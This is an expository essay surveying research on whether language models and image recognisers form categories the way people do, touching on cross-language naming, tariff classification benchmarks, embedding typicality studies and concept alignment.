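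For object use, though, hand and arm movements matter most, and they were one of the two kinds of movement on which GPT-4 matched people. It agreed with individual people slightly more than they agreed with each other, perhaps because its answers were closer to the average and so less erratic. It did worse on the torso, legs and mouth. GPT-4 has no hands, so its training data must have contained whatever it needed for these ratings.

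GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on properties that people's ratings associate with vision, and the strength of this association accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in improvement between properties. For Gemini and PaLM the figure was 26 per cent. The newer models also differed in other ways, but a general improvement in ability would not obviously favour visual properties. Studies of people born blind suggest that language can make up for a missing sense to a considerable extent, since they understand colour words much as sighted people do.

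All four models are now several generations old, and the ratings don't test whether they can use anything. Finding a new use for an object is a harder test. In 2023 Yufei Tian and colleagues released MacGyver, a collection of more than 1,600 problems that require people or models to use everyday objects in unusual ways. Language models of the time often proposed physically impossible actions, while people had more trouble with problems that needed specialised knowledge. One might expect the models' mistakes from a system that has read about objects but never handled them, but text that left out the relevant physical details could also produce them.

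More varied data therefore seem to be enough for machines to learn much of what artefact concepts require, including what things are normally for. The argument that they need bodily experience is strongest for judging whether an untried use would work, such as whether a particular shoe could drive in a particular nail. Even then, video or simulation might provide the missing information.

A machine needs to take into account what an object will be used for, even if it has plenty of data and a body. Labov's participants had handled cups and bowls all their lives, yet they named the same drawing differently when they imagined different contents. A model deciding whether a vessel is a cup needs to know, or guess, what someone will put in it.

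## What if a culture or a law sets the category?

The name people give a container depends on their language as well as on its contents. In 1999 the psychologist Barbara Malt and colleagues showed pictures of 60 common containers, mostly bottles, jars and the like, to speakers of American English, Argentine Spanish and Mandarin Chinese. Counting only the most common name for each container, the English speakers used seven words, the Spanish speakers 15 and the Chinese speakers five. The largest English group, "jar", had 19 containers, while the Chinese word *ping* covered 40.

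Speakers of the three languages also sorted the containers by similarity, and they agreed much more closely on the sorting than on the names. Ameel, Storms and colleagues found the same pattern among Dutch-speaking and French-speaking Belgians. Both groups presumably buy much the same bottles and jars, so the differences in naming probably come from the languages rather than the goods.

Furniture is a simpler example. English speakers distinguish seats for one person (chairs) from seats for several (sofas). Chinese speakers use *yizi* only for hard seats without upholstery, so a padded armchair is a chair but not a *yizi*.

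Even a machine that had learned people's similarity judgements perfectly would need to learn a particular language's naming habits before it could name these things. It couldn't infer those habits by examining the armchair more closely.

### Soap from poorer homes

In 2019, Terrance DeVries and colleagues tested image recognisers from companies including Google, Amazon and Microsoft on photographs of household goods from homes around the world. Accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for homes with an income under $50 a month than for homes with an income over $3,500 a month. It was 15 to 20 points lower for countries such as Somalia and Burkina Faso than for the United States. Several of the recognisers labelled bars of soap in a Nepalese home as food.

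A recogniser can go wrong on another country's goods in two ways. One is that the object looks different, or is in a different place, while the category stays the same. DeVries and colleagues mostly blamed this. Soap can be a bar or a pump bottle, and not everyone keeps a toothbrush in a bathroom. This is a distribution shift like the one that affected older classifiers when chairs lay on their sides, and training on more varied photographs is the natural remedy. SigLIP 2, a 2025 model trained on pictures with text in many languages, does better than its predecessor on most tests with geographically varied photographs, according to its developers.

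The other possibility is that people in the two places draw the category differently, as with chairs and *yizi*. More photographs of armchairs wouldn't help unless people who use the category labelled them. The 2019 test could hardly have detected this problem, because it used one list of categories for every home, so a recogniser could score 100 per cent and still get the local category wrong.

### Does a model keep one set of categories for all languages?

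Chatbots can answer in many languages, but they might use the same set of categories, probably an American one, in all of them. *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper by Gupta, Haarer and colleagues, looked for signs of this. The researchers used older studies in which people in the United States, France, Portugal, Germany and Spain listed as many members of a category as they could. Items that more people listed counted as more typical. The researchers then told GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to answer as a 35-year-old living in each country and rate each item's typicality from 1 to 10 in the local language.

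The table shows how well the rankings agreed between languages, first for people and then for the model. Each figure is the median correlation over the pairs of languages.

| Category | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Vehicles | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Animals | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Clothes | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Fruits | 0.42 | 0.89 |
| Musical instruments | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| Vegetables | 0.15 | 0.37 |
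| Professions | −0.11 | 0.38 |

The model seems to have ranked fruit in nearly the same order for every country, although people's rankings differed a good deal across the five countries. Vegetable rankings varied much more, both for people and for the model. These figures are based on only the 12 fruits and 10 vegetables that appeared in all five studies, so they could change a lot if a few items switched places.

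Within a single language, the model's answers matched people's best in French (an average correlation of 0.74) and English (0.69). The match was weaker in German (0.46) and Spanish (0.44), and much weaker in Portuguese (0.17). The amount of training text doesn't explain this well, since French makes up an estimated 3 per cent of it and English 28 per cent. The Portuguese figure probably understates how well the model can match people, because the data came from children aged 3 to 12 and the model was answering as an adult. The German data came from only twenty people.

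When the model was prompted in German or Spanish, its ratings correlated more strongly with the answers of Americans (above 0.58) than with those of Germans or Spaniards. This looks like an American default, but the comparison across languages used only the shared items, while the comparison within a language used all of them. Well-known items found in every country may be easier to rank.

A study from October 2026 gives almost the opposite impression. Wang, Qin and Liu (2026), in *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, compared 196 basic meanings, such as "green", "four" and "who", across 81 languages. For each language they took a model's embeddings of the words and measured the distance between every pair. They then checked whether the distances came in the same order in another language, using

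d = 1 − ρ,

where ρ is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. If "green" and "four" and all the other words had the same relations in both languages, d would be 0. If the two orders were unrelated, it would be 1.

The average was 0.91 with one model and 0.93 with another, so the correlations were below 0.1. The agreement was weak but real, since shuffling the words made it worse every time. Related languages were more alike than unrelated ones. Words that Wang and colleagues call "socio-cultural" agreed somewhat better than words for nature and motion (0.87 against 0.92 with the first model). This may be because the group includes numbers, colours and words for time, which have a fairly clear order or structure in many languages.

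Wang and colleagues used two old models, mBERT and XLM-R, and collected no judgements from people, so their results don't show that speakers of the 81 languages organise these meanings almost independently. They gave the models single words with no sentence around them, which is a poor way to get a clear meaning. They had to drop Javanese because more than half of its words had embeddings identical to those of other words. Some of the disagreement between the remaining languages is probably also noise from the models.

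The evidence doesn't support a single set of categories for all languages, although the fruit ratings come close to one. It also doesn't show that models draw boundaries where local speakers do, because typicality and distance are matters of degree and don't mark where a category ends. Malt's containers would test this better. A model that had learned Chinese usage should call about 40 of them *ping* when asked in Chinese, and divide the same pictures into jars, bottles and containers when asked in English.

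### How a tariff code is assigned

Customs law also varies from country to country, but much less than naming does, because more than 200 customs administrations use the same list, the Harmonized System, which the World Customs Organization maintains. The first two digits of a code give the chapter, the first four the heading and the first six the subheading. Countries then add their own digits, usually to make eight or ten. The United States has around 20,000 codes, according to Marketplace's *As tariffs get more complicated, AI has entered the chat* (2025). A software executive points out in the article that a smart watch could count as a watch, a computer, telecoms equipment or even a medical device.

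Customs officers choose between such possibilities by following rules in a fixed order.

1. They read the wording of the headings, together with legal notes that say what each section and chapter includes and excludes. If these settle the matter, the officers stop there.
2. If the product still fits several headings, the more specific one wins.
3. If it is a set or is made of several components, and no heading is more specific, it goes with whatever gives it its "essential character".
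4. They choose the subheading in the same way, comparing only subheadings within the heading they have chosen.

A product can be hard to classify because its properties may each point to a different code. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification*, give the example of plastic filament for a 3D printer. Someone who starts from the filament's material will find a subheading for polylactic acid, the plastic it is made of. But that subheading is for raw plastic, and the rules for the plastics chapter put form ahead of material. Thread more than a millimetre thick belongs under a different heading, whatever plastic it contains.

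### Dolls and mutants

In *Toy Biz, Inc. v. United States* (2003), Judge Judith Barzilay of the US Court of International Trade had to decide whether plastic figures of the X-Men were dolls. Toy Biz had imported figures of Marvel Comics characters from China in 1994. The Customs Service put them under the heading for dolls "representing only human beings" and charged 12 per cent duty. Toy Biz wanted them under "other toys", in a subheading for animals and non-human creatures, where the duty was 6.8 per cent.

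Barzilay first noted that "other toys" covers whatever is neither a doll nor a wheeled toy for children to ride. Nothing can be both a doll and an "other toy", so the rule about the more specific heading did not apply, and the case depended on what counts as a doll. Courts had accepted G.I. Joe figures as dolls under an older tariff, which had a heading simply for dolls. The new heading included the words about human beings, and Barzilay assumed that Congress had added them for a reason.

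She took "only" to mean "exclusively", using the Oxford English Dictionary. "Representing" was harder to define, because an explanatory note listed angels, robots, devils and monsters as non-human toys, even when they look mostly human. If "representing" just meant "resembling", an angel would fit both headings, which the tariff doesn't allow. So it had to mean something more, such as embodying a human being or serving as an example of one.

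To apply this to the figures, Barzilay had to look well beyond the wording of the tariff. Wolverine has claws and wolf-like hair and ears, and she held that even one non-human feature was enough to make a figure non-human. Longshot looks like a young man with long blond hair, so she relied on the packaging, which described his extraordinary abilities, and on people who know the comics knowing these characters as mutants. Kingpin was harder still, because he is a large man in a suit and has no superhuman powers in the stories. Barzilay ruled that he didn't represent a human being either, citing his small head, huge hands and the "fabled Spider-Man storyline".

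Only one item, Jumpsie, stayed a doll. She was a battery-powered girl who came with a toy trampoline, and Toy Biz wanted the law to treat the two as a toy set. Barzilay used the rule about essential character to classify them as a doll, because the doll would still be a plaything on its own, while the trampoline wouldn't be worth much without her.

A program that went by appearance would presumably have got Wolverine right and Kingpin wrong. A current vision-language model might well identify both characters and retrieve their stories, but it would also have to take into account that a character's story can outweigh an ordinary human body. Another judge might have disagreed about Kingpin. Customs officers were inconsistent too, having classified trolls as "other toys" but a stuffed elf as a doll.

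### Language models as customs officers

*HSCodeComp* (Yang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed test of language models. It uses 632 products from an online shop, with the sellers' own untidy descriptions and US codes that tariff experts assigned. The table gives the percentage of products for which each system got the first two, four, six, eight or all ten digits right. The last row is from Zhang and colleagues (2026), who used the same products but built their system for China's tariff and so stopped at the six digits that all countries share.

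| System | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79 | 64 | 45 | 23 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82 | 71 | 59 | 41 | 24 |
| GPT-5 | 82 | 71 | 60 | 41 | 29 |
| GPT-5 with web search and other tools | 82 | 72 | 62 | 52 | 47 |
| Qwen3.6-plus in a fixed workflow | – | 75 | 64 | – | – |

Yang and colleagues give a figure of 95 per cent for experienced human experts' accuracy on all ten digits. GPT-5 and its contemporaries were much less accurate, but those models are now old.

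Search tools raised GPT-5's score by 18 points at ten digits but by only 2 at six digits. Many of the errors in the last four digits therefore seem to come from lacking access to the American list, which is easy to fix. Errors in the heading are harder to fix, because there the model has to decide what kind of thing the product is. Decision rules written by experts didn't reliably help either. With them, one system lost 3 points, another gained less than 2 and a third stayed the same.

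Yuvraj and Devarakonda (2025), in *ATLAS*, found a similar pattern with official US rulings on products whose classification was in doubt. They trained an open model, Llama 3.3, on about 18,000 rulings and tested it on 200 others. Llama got the first six digits right for 57.5 per cent of the test rulings and all ten right for 40 per cent, while GPT-5 scored 55.5 and 25 per cent. The six-digit difference amounts to four rulings, which could easily be luck. Without the extra training, Llama had scored only about 21 and 2 per cent, so it learned a great deal about both the six shared digits and the four American ones, but its lead over GPT-5 was almost entirely in the last four.

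Yuvraj and Devarakonda work for a company that sells a tariff tool. They gave GPT-4o-mini the rulings and the correct codes, and had it write the product descriptions for their test. This weakens the test because a description could contain hints that a real importer wouldn't give, or omit a detail that decided the ruling.

Zhang and colleagues tried to make the model follow the officers' procedure. Their system extracts the product's material, form and function from the description, then retrieves about forty possible headings and narrows them to about ten by their wording alone. It loads the legal notes only after this, and they can eliminate a heading that looked right. It then chooses three headings, moves on to the subheadings, and quotes the notes that support its answer. The system scored a few points higher than GPT-5 with search tools, but it used a different, newer model, so it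 is hard to tell how much the procedure itself contributed.

The system's three choices included the correct heading 91.5 per cent of the time. In 102 of the 158 cases where its first choice was wrong, the correct heading was its second or third choice. It got the 3D-printer filament wrong, choosing the code for raw polylactic acid.

### When the experts' answer is in doubt

Zhang and colleagues then examined the 226 products for which their system's six-digit code differed from the official one. Another language model assessed each case from the legal texts, and an expert trained in customs classification confirmed or overruled its judgment.

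| Finding | Products |
|---|---|
| The system's answer has better support in the rules | 96 |
| The official answer has better support | 34 |
| Professionals could reasonably disagree | 83 |
| The description or the official answer is faulty | 13 |

One of the disputed answers concerned a self-adhesive screen protector. The official code was for "other articles of plastics", but there is a heading that names self-adhesive plastic film, and the more specific heading wins. If we count the first and last groups in the system's favour, its accuracy at six digits rises from 64 to about 81 per cent. (Zhang and colleagues say 85.8, but their own counts don't add up to that.)

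This is probably too generous. They checked only the products on which the system disagreed with the official answer, so they missed any mistakes the two shared. The expert also saw another model's opinion before deciding. Yang and colleagues had a senior expert redo a tenth of their products, and that expert disagreed with only 2 per cent of the answers, whereas the audit implies that about one in six is wrong or faulty. Experts with the same habits might repeat each other's mistakes, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

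Professionals could disagree on 83 of the products, which make up 13 per cent of the whole test. One is a control board for a washing machine, which could be classified as a part of the machine or as an electrical control panel, and there are precedents for both. A system can't be simply right or wrong about such a product until someone with authority has ruled on it.

### Rules without a judge

Someone does have that authority in law. Legislators write down what a heading covers, officials issue rulings, and an importer who disagrees can go to court, as the Nixes did over their tomatoes. The process can be slow. Barzilay's opinion was the fourth in the case and came nine years after the toys arrived, by which time all toys entered the United States free of duty. The international list later dropped the separate heading for dolls. But the court did answer the question, and a machine could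 have looked up the answer.

*Ping* covers forty of Malt's containers only because Chinese speakers use it that way, so a machine has to learn the category from examples of their speech or by asking them. When speakers disagree about a jar, no court decides which of them is wrong, so a model that gives one confident answer loses some of the information. A good model of usage would show that most people use one word and some use another, whereas a customs declaration needs a single code.

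Written criteria also change on known dates. In 2022 the Harmonized System gained a heading for flat-panel display modules, and the screen assembly of a phone moved there from the heading for phone parts. A model that had learned the earlier list perfectly would then have misclassified phone screens until it was given the current list. Ordinary usage changes too, but without an announced date, so a machine would have to detect the change in newer text.

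The two kinds of category overlap, because courts turn to culture when the written law doesn't settle a case. Justice Gray relied on how people serve tomatoes, and Barzilay on comic books. A model given only the tariff and its notes could not have classified Longshot. The jam directive is an exception, since it lists carrots as fruit regardless of popular opinion.

Having a judge doesn't make a machine's work easy to check. In *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, the policy institute IAPS looked at the related job of deciding which export controls apply to a product. It tried a few example questions on Claude Opus 4.8 with a tool for looking up federal regulations. IAPS argues that checking a classification takes as much effort as making one, so having a person review the model's answers saves no labour, and the model has to be at least as reliable as a licensing officer.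 That seems right when the reviewer starts from nothing. For tariffs, a shortlist of three headings with the relevant notes attached might still save an officer some time, provided the officer remembers that the right heading is missing from the list in about one case in twelve.

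## Do language models draw category boundaries where people do?

People learn categories such as "fruit" and *ping* mostly from how others use the words, and language models train on an enormous amount of such usage. To test whether models learn the same categories, researchers either measure which words lie close together in a model's embeddings or ask the model the kind of question that psychologists ask people. Models tend to look more human when questioned, though some of their answers are odd.

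### A thousand items and forty models

Shani, LeCun and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, took the first approach. They digitised three sets of results from the 1970s, two by Rosch and one by McCloskey and Glucksberg, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories. They compared these with the embeddings of more than 40 models. The largest had 72 billion parameters (the adjustable values in a network). The smaller ones included BERT-large, an older model that learned by filling in missing words, and Word2Vec, which gives each word one fixed embedding. The method requires access to a model's internal numbers, so they left out the closed models that lead the field.

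Shani and colleagues took each model's static embeddings, which come from its input layer and are the same in every sentence. They also took the embeddings that later layers computed for each word in a neutral sentence such as "This is a robin." They divided the items into as many clusters as there were human categories, using k-means, which puts each item in the cluster whose average is nearest.

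To compare the clusters with the categories, they used adjusted mutual information (AMI). A common version is

AMI = (I − E) / (H − E).

I is the mutual information, the number of bits of information that an item's cluster gives about its category. E is the average I for random clusters of the same sizes. H is the average entropy of the two groupings, and I equals H when the two groupings match perfectly. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means a match no better than chance.

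Suppose people sort eight foods into four fruits, including the tomato, and four vegetables, and a model's clusters are the same except that the tomato is with the vegetables. The mutual information (I) is then 0.55 bits, the amount expected by chance (E) is 0.12, and the average entropy of the two groupings (H) is 0.98, so the adjusted mutual information (AMI) is 0.50. A model can therefore get a middling score while making fairly few mistakes, at least when there are only two categories.

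The models averaged about 0.45 with static embeddings and 0.55 at their best layer. BERT-large, with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60. Larger models did no better than smaller ones in English, but they did do better when Shani and colleagues translated the items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian, perhaps because the small models had seen too little text in those languages. The static average is hard to reconcile with the paper's detailed listing, where no model's static score reaches 0.3, so the best-layer average is probably safer to quote.

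Some of the mismatch may come from the data and methods used to measure it. Rosch's data include the bat as an atypical bird, so a model that separated bats from birds would score lower. A static embedding also uses one vector for all of a word's meanings, and "saw" has 28 in WordNet, though most of the items have only one or two. K-means puts each item in exactly one cluster, so a tomato is grouped with either the fruits or the vegetables even if it lies near both.

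The clusters show that models separate birds from furniture much as people do. They show less about where a category ends, because k-means assigns every item to a cluster, including items that a person would say belong to none of the groups.

### Robins, penguins and embeddings

Shani and colleagues also tested typicality, by correlating people's ratings of how typical an item is with how close its embedding is to that of the category name. People rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, so a model whose ranking roughly matches theirs would have "robin" closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. The table gives results for the 552 items in the larger of Rosch's two studies, first using static embeddings and then using the layer that had produced the best clusters. CLIP is a vision-language model, and only its text encoder was tested.

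| Model | Static embeddings | Best layer for clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.35 | – |
| CLIP (text part) | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| BERT-large | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 2 (27 billion parameters) | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Most models scored below 0.2, and the layers that separated categories best were often worse at ranking the members within them. Word2Vec, from 2013, beat every modern chatbot-style model on this test. It seems more likely that modern models store typicality in a form this test doesn't detect than that they have lost a sense of it that Word2Vec had. Word2Vec has only distances between words, whereas Llama can combine its embeddings in many further steps before it answers.

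Studies that ask models directly for typicality ratings support the second explanation. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Heyman and Heyman in which ChatGPT's ratings were comparable to those of human participants, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.64. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's ratings in English matched people's about as well. The studies used different models, so this isn't a clean comparison, but a model can evidently rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin without keeping "robin" especially close to "bird".

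Another possibility is that embeddings contain the human ranking but mix it up with everything else a model knows about a word. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tried to separate it out with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a short list of active features, many of which researchers can interpret. They measured the similarity of two words as

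similarity = features active for both / features active for either.

If "robin" and "bird" each activated 40 features and shared 20, their similarity would be the 20 shared features divided by the 60 distinct ones, or 0.33. On the same human data, this measure recovered people's categories no better than ordinary embeddings did, and its typicality rankings were essentially unrelated to people's. The main results come from a very small model, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters.

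The reanalysis supports Shani and colleagues' finding, but a second experiment weakens that support. Bolik and colleagues put up to five adjectives in front of each of 200 nouns, and some of the noun's original features switched off. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the features for "shovel" should have stayed active, with some for "yellow" added. If mentioning a shovel's colour switches off some of the features for "shovel", overlap between lists of active features may be a poor guide to what the model treats as a shovel.

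Shani and colleagues blame the weak typicality results on training, since the models that did worst had learned to predict the next word. This training counts only one continuation as correct, even though "this website is safe to" could continue with "browse", "visit" or "navigate". Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Concept Training for Human-Aligned Language Models*, trained models to predict sets of related words, and the models' similarity judgements moved closer to people's. The benchmarks tested similarity between words, so the result doesn't show whether the models' category boundaries also moved closer to people's.

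### Do models compress too much?

The boldest claim in *From Tokens to Thoughts* is that models compress meaning aggressively, whereas people keep categories that are less compact but richer. Shani and colleagues score a grouping of N items by

L = complexity + β × distortion,

where lower is better and β is set to 1. Complexity is the number of bits needed to say which group an item is in. If the groups have sizes n₁, n₂ and so on, then

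complexity = log₂ N − (n₁ log₂ n₁ + n₂ log₂ n₂ + …) / N.

Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its group. Putting every item in one group makes the complexity zero and the distortion large, and giving each item its own group does the opposite. The k-means clusters of the models' embeddings had lower L than the human categories for every number of clusters Shani and colleagues tried.

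Comparing human categories with k-means clusters by their distortion in a model's embeddings favors k-means. Distortion measures how far items lie from the center of their group, and k-means chooses its groups to reduce it, but people did not use those embeddings to form their categories. Suppose a model's embeddings put an apple at 0 on a line, a peach at 1, a tomato at 5 and a carrot at 6. The two clusters with the least distortion are the apple with the peach and the tomato with the carrot. A person who groups the tomato with the apple and peach, because all three are botanically fruits, gets a worse score.

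| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means: apple and peach, tomato and carrot | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Botanist: apple, peach and tomato, carrot alone | 0.81 | 3.50 | 4.31 |

A cook would group these foods as k-means does. By this measure, the cook's grouping compresses efficiently and the botanist's doesn't, but the calculation doesn't show how either of them thinks. With different embeddings, the botanist's grouping would have scored better. A fair test would also score both groupings on a map made from people's own similarity judgements, where the model's clusters might well be the loose ones.

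The result does show that human categories aren't the tightest clusters available in these embeddings, as the AMI scores had already suggested. L doesn't seem to predict practical performance either. Across 13 models, its correlation with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was −0.20, which could easily be due to chance.

Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, avoid this problem by testing colour words, for which there is an independent yardstick. A language with one word for all colours is very simple, but a listener learns nothing from the word. A language with hundreds of colour words is precise but complicated. They measure the balance by

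F = I(M; W) − β × I(W; U),

where the first term is how much information the speaker's words carry about the speaker's meanings, and the second is how much the words tell a listener about the actual colour. Lower F is again better, and β now sets how much precision counts. Human languages come close to the best possible balance. The distances between colours come from human perception, so people's categories and models' categories face the same test.

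Imel and Zaslavsky had 39 models name 330 colours, shown as coloured squares or described by numbers. Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 model came close to the way English speakers divide up colours. Many other models used simpler colour-naming systems than English, and Llama 3.3 did poorly for a model with 70 billion parameters. A few, including Olmo 2, drew boundaries more like those of languages with very few speakers than those of English.

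A model could do well on this test by imitating English text, so a second experiment used made-up words. The researchers randomly assigned the words to colours, showed a model a small sample of the pairings and had it name all 330 colours. A sample of its answers became the examples for the next round. When people did this in an earlier experiment, the random systems gradually turned into orderly ones like those of real languages. The models' systems also became more efficient and more human-like, but only Gemini 2.0 ended up with the same range of simple and complex systems as people. The other models moved towards simpler ones.

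That drift is better evidence of over-compression than the L scores, because people and models did the same task and the researchers scored them the same way. But the model that learned best from examples did not show it, which suggests that the weakness is in particular models rather than language models in general. Colours are also easier to study this way than foods, because researchers have a good map of how people perceive them.

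### Three ways of asking

If a model has a stable concept of a lizard, its answers about lizards should fit together however someone asks. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, tested this on GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. They chose 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians and used three tasks:

- listing a thing's features, then checking which features apply to each of the others
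- choosing which of two things is more like a third
- rating the similarity of two things from 1 to 7.

The researchers used the results of each task to build a map of the 30 things, then measured how much of the variation in distances on one map could be predicted from the distances on another.

| Tasks compared | People (%) | GPT-3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Features and choices | 96 | 72 |
| Features and ratings | 84 | under 50 |
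| Choices and ratings | 72 | under 50 |

The human figures are impressive because the features came from Dutch-speaking Belgians in the early 2000s and the other answers came from Americans about twenty years later. Suresh and colleagues suggest that people draw on the same core knowledge in all three tasks and that GPT-3 may not, since it computes a word's meaning from the surrounding text each time.

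Another possible explanation for the low figures is that GPT-3 was bad at giving numbers on a scale, which would lower the agreement in two of the three comparisons even if its concept of a lizard was stable. Both low figures involve its ratings, which also matched people's ratings poorly (51 per cent), while its feature lists matched people's well (89 per cent). Its results on the other two tasks agreed with each other as well as people's choices and ratings did. The high percentages are also easier to reach than they look, because any map that separates tools from reptiles gets most of the distances roughly right.

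GPT-3 is many generations old, so these figures are weak evidence about current chatbots. The test is still useful if the purpose stays the same throughout, because people want a model to group tomatoes more closely with carrots when someone mentions dinner. None of the tasks here mentioned a purpose, so they gave the model no reason to change how it grouped a lizard.

A model may also handle broad and narrow categories inconsistently, for example by classifying a fir as a plant but failing to name kinds of fir. Pedrotti and colleagues asked 365 Italian speakers to list types of 187 everyday things, such as dogs, pasta and hammers, and gave eight models the same task. They counted a model's answer as valid if it appeared at least once in a large collection of Italian web pages. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters gave valid answers 82 per cent of the time, and a small Mistral model 53 per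 cent. Averaged over the models, 85 per cent of answers for foods were valid, but only 52 per cent of those for plants. People also found it easiest to name types of food and hardest to name types of plant.

The invalid answers often extended a familiar pattern too far. Llama turned the name of a real fir into "red California fir", which doesn't exist, and went from candelabra with five arms to one with 13. An expression missing from the web pages isn't necessarily absurd, since someone could presumably make a candelabrum with 13 arms, but people wouldn't list it as a type.

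Pedrotti and colleagues also checked whether the models could name the category from its examples and whether they ranked the examples as people did. Agreement with people was low overall and varied a lot between subjects. The models were open ones from 2023 and 2024, and most were small. Since the largest Llama did much better than the others at producing real examples, larger and newer models may well be able to name real firs.

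### Is an olive a vehicle?

Asking a language model whether a car is a vehicle is a weak test, because its training text contains the answer many times. Rane, Lake and Griffiths (2026), in *Investigating Concept Alignment Using Implausible Category Members*, therefore also asked about implausible members, such as whether an olive is a vehicle. They took items from Rosch and Mervis's six categories, tested them against both the right and wrong categories, and compared models' answers with people's. Each category has twenty items, so there are 120 possible matching pairs and 600 mismatched ones.

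Asking a model whether an item belongs to a category tests boundaries much more directly than clustering does, because the model can exclude the item. Some of the answers were strange. Models classified "words" as vehicles and as clothing, several of the vegetables as fruit, and things from other categories as weapons.

Words could loosely be called a vehicle because they carry ideas, but it is harder to find a sense in which they are clothing. "Words" was presumably one of Rosch and Mervis's examples of weapons, where it makes sense because words can hurt. People seem to notice that such an example is figurative and don't extend it to clothing.

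The models' answers about vegetables are less clearly mistakes. A model that calls a cucumber a fruit may just be using the botanical definition, like the chatbots that called the tomato a fruit. Asking about several foods would help show whether the model is following a different rule or is confused.

| Is it a fruit? | Botanist | Cook | European jam rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cucumber | yes | no | yes |
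| Carrot | no | no | yes |
| Rhubarb | no | yes | yes |

A model that answers yes, no and no is following botany, and a cook can correct it by saying that the question is about cooking. A model that counts a carrot but not a cucumber as a fruit isn't following any of these rules, and it would be harder to trust with everyday tasks such as writing a shopping list.

People don't always draw a clear category boundary to compare a model's with. *Quantum Interference and Superposition in Cognition*, a 2007 paper, analyses an experiment in which 40 students judged how far various things belonged to categories. The olive scored 0.5 for "fruits" and 0.1 for "vegetables", but 0.8 for "fruits or vegetables". If belonging worked like ordinary set membership, the last figure could not exceed the sum of the other two. A model that gave a firm yes or no about olives would be more consistent than the students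 but less like them. Nobody has this trouble deciding whether an olive is a vehicle, so implausible pairs are a fairer test than borderline ones.

Weapons are a functional category, and ordinary objects can serve as weapons. Someone can be killed with a car or strangled with a scarf. But in everyday speech, people usually keep "weapon" for things made or carried for fighting, and would call a scarf a weapon only after someone had used it as one. A model that applied the word to anything usable as a weapon might flag many of the listings in a household goods shop. Rane and colleagues report that the mismatches they found carry over into problematic behaviour, with implications for AI safety.

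### Concepts before values

Much AI safety research aims to build systems that share human values, a goal called value alignment. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane and colleagues argue that people and machines must first share the concepts they use to understand the world. For example, if a guest asks for no fruit in the salad, a machine can't respect that preference without knowing whether the guest counts tomatoes as fruit.

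Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, apply a version of the argument to machines that infer what people want from what they do. In their example, Alice would rather get coffee at a bakery than at a fast-food restaurant. She can reach the bakery only through a building that she doesn't know is unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked will conclude that she prefers the fast-food restaurant.

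The usual method looks for the rewards R that best explain a person's route ζ:

P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) × P(R).

It assumes that the person understands what each action does. The alternative is to infer the rewards together with T̃, the person's own simplified picture of the situation:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃).

To show how much harm the usual method could do, Rane and colleagues give an upper limit on the difference in performance between a machine that takes the person's picture into account and one that doesn't:

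difference ≤ d × γ × R_max / (1 − γ)².

Here R_max is the largest reward, γ is how much the next step counts compared with the present one, and d, which runs from 0 to 2, is how far the person's picture departs from reality. The limit grows very quickly as γ approaches 1, but we learn little about Alice from it. Mistaking an open door for a wall makes d equal to 2, so with γ at 0.9 the limit is 180 times the largest reward. Any plan is then worth between minus 10 and 10 times the largest reward, so the difference could never exceed 20 times that reward anyway.

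The simulation by Rane and colleagues is more convincing. It used three small mazes in which some squares look like parts of a wall but let people through. A simulated person who preferred the pink goal but didn't know about these squares reached it in only one maze and settled for the yellow goal in the other two. The standard program inferred with confidence that this person preferred yellow. A second program, which also inferred how the person pictured the maze, got the preference right. A hundred people who watched the same routes reasoned much more like the second program.

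This is good evidence that a machine can misread people's values if it ignores how they see a situation. But the machine only needs a good model of their concepts and doesn't have to share them. Alice had a false belief about a door, and the successful program didn't adopt that belief. It represented the door as open and accounted for Alice not knowing this. Similarly, a botanist can shop for a cook without giving up the botanical definition of fruit, as long as the botanist knows which sense the cook means.

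Weak typicality correlations in embeddings therefore give the argument little support, since a model can place "robin" and "bird" at an unusual distance from each other and still understand a request about birds. The answers about implausible members matter more, because a model that applies "weapon" too widely may follow a rule about weapons faithfully and still do something nobody wanted. Even then, a machine may have to learn the category and the preference together, as the successful program in the mazes did, rather than settle the concepts first. What counts as a vegetable, for example, depends partly on what cooks want from one.

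## Can a model apply a concept it can define?

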